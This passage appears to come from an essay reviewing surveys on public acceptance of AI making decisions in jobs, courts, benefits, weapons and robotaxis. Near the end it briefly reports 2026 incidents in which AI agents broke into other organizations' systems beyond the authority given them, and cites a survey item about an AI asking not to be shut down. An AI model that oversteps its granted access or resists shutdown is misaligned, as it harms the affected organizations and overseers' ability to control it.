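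Friis and Riley used a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance to identify objections of principle. The scale measures how strongly people think using AI in a job is wrong regardless of the benefits. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores for ten occupations, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, and 5.52 for athletes. File clerks scored lowest of the ten, at 2.17.

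Administrative law judges and similar hearing officers, who hear appeals over disability benefits, scored 5.62, just below therapists. The ten occupations include no doctors. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is capable but people reject it. The public may be right about that job, since Michigan's automated MiDAS system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud.

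The high scores probably reflect several different objections. A human athlete's errors don't harm anyone the way a doctor's errors harm a patient, and a race between machines would defeat the purpose of watching people compete. The essay *what will remain for people to do*, on the future of work, separates "preference limits" to automation, where people prefer a human process, from "moral limits", where they think a task needs human moral judgment. Athletes seem to fall under preference limits, judges under moral limits, and childcare may fall under both. Of the five high-scoring occupations, only judges mainly exercise authority over other people, so the 12% is a poor measure of how many Americans hold human authority sacred.

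The scores for single occupations are also rough. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. If individual answers typically varied by 1.8 points, which is a guess, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.7. The scores are precise enough to distinguish judges from file clerks, but not to show that people object more to automated clergy than to automated judges.

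A bigger limitation for the argument from lives saved is that Friis and Riley offered participants better performance and lower cost, but did not say that anyone would die if a person kept the job. To someone who thinks judging is sacred, trading human judgment for those benefits is taboo. A reminder of deaths in the disability queue might have met less resistance.

### Choosing between a human and an algorithm

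Bansak and Paulson's *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)* reports a larger experiment, in which 9,000 participants chose between pairs of imaginary decision-makers for two tasks, approving bank loans and deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Each profile said whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm and gave three measures of its performance. Since the researchers varied all of these features, they could estimate how much the label "human" affected participants' choices when performance was the same.

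The preference for a human decision-maker was fairly small. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’* reports that people favored the human by 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 points for pretrial release. If most participants had held a protected value, they would have picked the human nearly every time, whatever the figures showed. The preference was stronger for pretrial release, where a person's liberty was at stake, as one would expect if some of the preference was moral.

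Participants' beliefs about whether people or algorithms do the job better mattered more than the "human" or "algorithm" label itself. For pretrial release, 44% of those who thought algorithms generally outperform people chose a human over an algorithm, compared with 63% of those who thought people were better. This 19-point gap is more than twice the average preference for humans.

Search Engine Journal goes too far in inferring that the preference for humans "isn't a fixed moral stance at all". An average of 7.6 points could hide a minority who always choose the human, much as the averages in the kidney survey hid firm opponents. People who dislike the idea of a machine judge may also convince themselves that it makes more mistakes, so the dislike could cause the belief rather than result from it. And participants' existing beliefs still predicted their choices when they saw performance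 figures. Some presumably did not trust the figures or did not think they measured what matters, and an advocate who publishes a death count will face the same doubts.

### Which uses people reject, and why

Surveys of a single occupation or decision can't show why some uses of AI are so much less acceptable than others. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 uses in a survey of 589 American adults. Each person rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability.

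The table shows seven uses that bear on human-decision requirements. The percentages are the shares of participants who ticked each description.

| What the AI does | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on launching conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 11% | 64% | 64% |
| Sets criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% | 62% |
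| Performs surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% | 49% |
| Decides asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| Drives a car with nobody aboard | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 28% | 38% |
| Determines eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 20% | 60% |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 38% | 46% |

All seven fall below 4, the neutral point, but the reasons differ. Nearly everyone thought driverless cars were risky and only about a third thought they benefited anyone, but few found them unnatural. That looks like a judgment about performance, and it is largely mistaken if Waymo's record is sound. Automated sentencing seemed almost as risky, but half the participants also thought it unnatural and most thought it reduced accountability, and a lower error rate would not directly address either objection.

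Eriksson and colleagues also fitted equations that predict a use's acceptability from the share of people who ticked each description. For personal uses, among which they counted driverless cars, the equation is:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × reduces accountability

For uses by organizations, it is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

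These equations allow a rough guess at what a successful campaign about safety would achieve. Suppose that after the campaign only 40% of the public called a use risky and 80% saw a benefit, while the other three shares stayed the same.

| What the AI does | Actual rating | Prediction from current views | Prediction after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives a car with nobody aboard | 3.43 | 3.35 | 5.14 |
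| Sets criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 1.83 | 3.29 |
| Decides on launching conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 1.36 | 3.02 |

After the campaign, driverless cars would become clearly acceptable. Automated sentencing and bombing would gain nearly as much acceptance, but most people would still oppose them. The equation for organizations gives a similar result, with driverless cars at about 4.9.

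This example is only an illustration, because the equations describe differences between uses at one time, and changing beliefs about a single use might have a larger or smaller effect. People may also tick "risky" because they already dislike a use. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the descriptions given by people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The descriptions then explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, down from 91.4%. So the link between the descriptions and acceptance is real, but it partly reflects general liking or disliking. But the example may be too pessimistic about sentencing, because people who came to trust the software might also find it less unnatural.

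### What people say would change their minds

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) described five uses of AI to each of 197 Americans and asked whether someone should develop each one, why, and what would reverse their answer. On average, about 83% of participants favored an AI that gives technical support, 67% an AI that gives medical assessments, 52% an AI lawyer and 38% an AI elementary school teacher.

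When participants said what would change their minds, 53.3% of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, including its accuracy, bias and privacy. Answers also mentioned effects on society, such as unemployment (42.3%), and how people would use the system (31.8%). Almost nobody said that nothing would change their mind.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that people can be persuaded by data. The survey asked participants to complete a sentence about when they would reverse their view, which made it awkward to say "never". Participants also favored the technology in about 70% of cases, so most of the answers describe what might turn a supporter against it. They show more clearly that a bad safety record would lose support than that a good one would win over opponents. Those who opposed a use most often mentioned its effects on society, and a lower death rate would not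 address concerns such as teachers losing their jobs.

Mun and colleagues also used a language model to sort the explanations into those that weighed costs and benefits and those that appealed to a rule, such as the belief that children need a human teacher. Rules appeared in 30% of the explanations about AI teachers and 22% of those about AI lawyers, the two uses with the least support. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91% of the explanations about technical support, which had the most support of the five professional uses. People may reject a machine because of a rule, or they may reject it first and then cite a rule to explain why. One participant said they would turn against an AI health coach if it harmed "even one person", which sounds like weighing outcomes but works as an absolute rule.

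Some participants would accept the machine in a smaller role. One supported an AI for government benefits if it read and screened applications but made no decisions. This fits nine studies published in 2018 by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, which found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced this aversion somewhat. Their participants had not used today's chatbots, so the results are a better guide to where the aversion started than to how strong it is now.

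People seem to be more comfortable with machines that enforce a rule someone else has made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, report five studies in which people rated AI more favorably than humans in this role, which includes tasks such as checking whether a clothing company's suppliers use forced labor. They argue that people suspect human inspectors of ulterior motives, such as wanting to please the sales department, but don't suspect machines of having any motives.

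This preference may not extend to government, because the studies concern how consumers see companies. If it does, it could help explain why people object less to software that determines benefits than to software that sets sentences. The value of impartial enforcement also depends on the rule being enforced, and Robodebt's rule was unlawful.

### Machines that kill

Weapons are the hardest test of whether opposition depends on results, and public opinion about them is less absolute than the low ratings for automated bombing suggest. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analyze a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that detects and destroys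 enemy units without human intervention.

The autonomous defense system had the least support in every country. Support fell when a use was lethal or outside human control, and fell most when it was both. Still, Britain was the only country where the defense system's average rating, 3.89, was below the scale's midpoint of 4.

Americans in this survey were therefore at least neutral about a machine that kills soldiers by itself, while those Eriksson and colleagues surveyed gave 1.34 to an AI that decides whether to launch bombs or missiles. The surveys used different samples and scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. The first question described defense against enemy units on a battlefield, while the second left people free to imagine bombs falling on a city. If people's answers depended only on whether a machine makes the decision to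 kill, they would be the same for both questions.

Jungherr and colleagues also measured opposition on principle, by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They calculated how strongly this attitude predicted support for military AI, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The figure was −0.02 for all six uses together, which is practically nothing, and −0.17 for the autonomous defense system alone. Belief in the general benefits of AI was a much better predictor, at 0.63 and 0.74 respectively.

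Principled opposition therefore exists but is narrow, and even where it matters most, people's general opinion of AI matters more. The survey can't show whether this opposition would persist if people saw evidence that autonomous weapons spared civilians, because the questions never varied the outcome. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research by Horowitz and Maxey in which some opposition depended on how well people expected the weapons to work. Someone who agrees with a statement containing "never" may not have thought about exceptions, as Baron and Leshner found with other protected values.

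### An experiment that states the deaths

No respondents in these surveys learned how many lives are lost by requiring human decisions and then judged whether to keep the requirement. The closest research is on paying kidney donors, where respondents considered different numbers of extra transplants.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could describe a law that keeps officials in charge of disability claims and randomly tell participants that it leads to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 extra deaths a year. They would also ask whether participants believed the number, since people who doubt it could give the same answer as people who believe it but don't care. Other versions could vary who supplied the estimate, what happens to the workers, and whether a person hears appeals. With about 1,600 people for each version, the test could reliably detect a change in support from 50% to 55%.

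Showing people realistic numbers might do less to weaken opposition to machine decisions than some expect. The likely death toll of one city's robotaxi rule, or of delays in disability hearings, is far smaller than the national totals that campaigners quote. People who learned this might conclude that requiring human decision-makers does less harm than they had feared.

### Familiarity and the politics of robotaxis

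In data from Eriksson and colleagues, people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it overall (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). For personal uses, people with more experience of a particular use tended to accept that use more, with a typical correlation of 0.34. People with experience also tended to see more benefit and less risk. Robotaxis offer the best test of whether experience changes minds outside a survey, because they operate in some American cities and not others.

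The correlation between experience with AI and acceptance of it could mean that using AI reassures people, or that people who already like AI use it more. The difference matters for a city about to admit robotaxis. Eriksson and colleagues point out that there was also a correlation, though a weaker one (0.21), for uses by organizations, which people often can't choose. Few of their participants had any experience of driverless cars (the average was 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5), so opinion may still change a lot. It could change in either direction, since some people's experience will be bad, such as being stuck behind a stalled Waymo in a blackout.

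Local politics is consistent with the idea that familiarity makes people more favorable to robotaxis, but doesn't prove it. The recent city proposals to put a person in every robotaxi came from Boston and Minneapolis, which are not among the five places in Waymo's published record. But Waymo began in places with welcoming laws and good weather, so residents of Phoenix might have been more favorable than those of Boston before the first car arrived. To separate the effect of familiarity from existing attitudes, pollsters would need to survey the same people before and after a service opened, and compare them with people in a similar city without one.

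People's confidence in their own driving, as well as unfamiliarity, can keep published safety data from persuading them. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan attributed the extreme safety people demand of self-driving cars partly to their belief, which Slotkin also mentions, that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this can accept every figure Waymo publishes about the average driver and still expect to be safer driving themselves. The studies predate large robotaxi fleets, but they are a reason to compare the cars with careful, sober drivers as well as with all drivers.

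The argument that machines save lives has had little visible effect on legislators. Colorado's legislators passed the 2026 truck bill by large majorities despite the industry's safety arguments. Governor Polis cited safety when he vetoed it, but he had vetoed a similar bill the year before, so the argument may have given him a reason for a position he already held. Minneapolis was considering its driver rule four months after Slotkin and Topol's letter appeared.

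These votes are weak evidence that legislators regard human authority as sacred. Unions supported the bills partly to save jobs, and a legislator can find the safety data convincing and still vote with the union. A better test would be a law that guaranteed the drivers' incomes and left the choice between human and machine open. If opposition then collapsed, that would suggest it had mostly been about jobs. Nobody has proposed such a law to a legislature on a large enough scale to settle the question.

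### Three possible outcomes

**Human authority could lose its special status one domain at a time.** People would accept machines in driving, then perhaps in routine diagnosis and benefit claims, as machines built a track record in each. The rise from 30% to 58% in the occupation survey, the small preference for human decision-makers in the bail experiment, and the mainly practical objections to driverless cars all support this. The change would probably be slow, since Baron and Leshner found that flexibility about one protected value did not spread to others.

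For opposition to weaken, people also have to notice that the machines are better. Passengers can see that a robotaxi stops at red lights. But when software refuses a claim, the claimant learns nothing about how accurate the software is on average, and the many claimants it pays promptly have no reason to think about it.

**The special status could shrink to cover only decisions about punishment, war and government.** This fits well with the survey of 100 uses, in which uses involving force, punishment or the right to stay in a country had some of the lowest ratings. People objected to them for reasons that would remain even if AI performed better. Letting AI draft new political policies scored 2.62, below driverless cars and benefit decisions. Caring for children would probably remain off limits too, but for reasons that have little to do with authority.

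The firmest opposition to automation might cover only some of the decisions made within a single agency. Americans were only mildly opposed to software that determines eligibility for benefits, but found it repugnant to automate the judges who hear appeals. A government could respect both opinions by letting software approve claims and having people conduct the hearings. Whether this satisfied people who want a human judge would depend on how long they had to wait for a hearing.

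People also seem to want to keep a more general authority over machines. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which 85% of Americans said AIs should remain subservient to humans. In their own data, people were on average willing to let an organization shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing (mean rating 5.24). Someone can hold this view and still be happy to ride in a robotaxi, because delegating the driving leaves that authority in place.

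Even the core of the opposition may not last. The nine-country survey found considerable tolerance for an autonomous weapon described as defensive, and armies under attack have stronger reasons than robotaxi passengers to accept a machine that works. If enough exceptions seem reasonable, people who now say "never" may come to accept machine decisions when the stakes are high.

**Opposition could harden after accidents and other AI incidents.** The record of the systems described so far only partly supports this. The Cruise accident helped end the company, but Waymo later expanded in the same state, and Britain's tax authority responded to its child benefit errors by repairing the program.

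The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, might have a broader effect because the agents exceeded the authority people gave them. Friis and Riley, Eriksson and colleagues, and Jungherr and colleagues all collected their data before companies disclosed the incidents that summer. It is also unclear whether fear of AI would increase or reduce opposition to machine decisions. In the military survey, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a powerful technology if its rivals will have it anyway.

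Opposition to machine decisions would have hardened if it stayed high after the faults were repaired, and if people who once asked for better safety data started to say that no data could matter. A fall in approval after bad news would not be enough to show this, because people who judge machines by their performance would also react that way. Opposition could harden if support for human control became a sign of political allegiance. Repeating the occupation survey every year would give an early warning, particularly if the share of jobs considered off limits to machines on principle began to rise from 12% while the machines improved.
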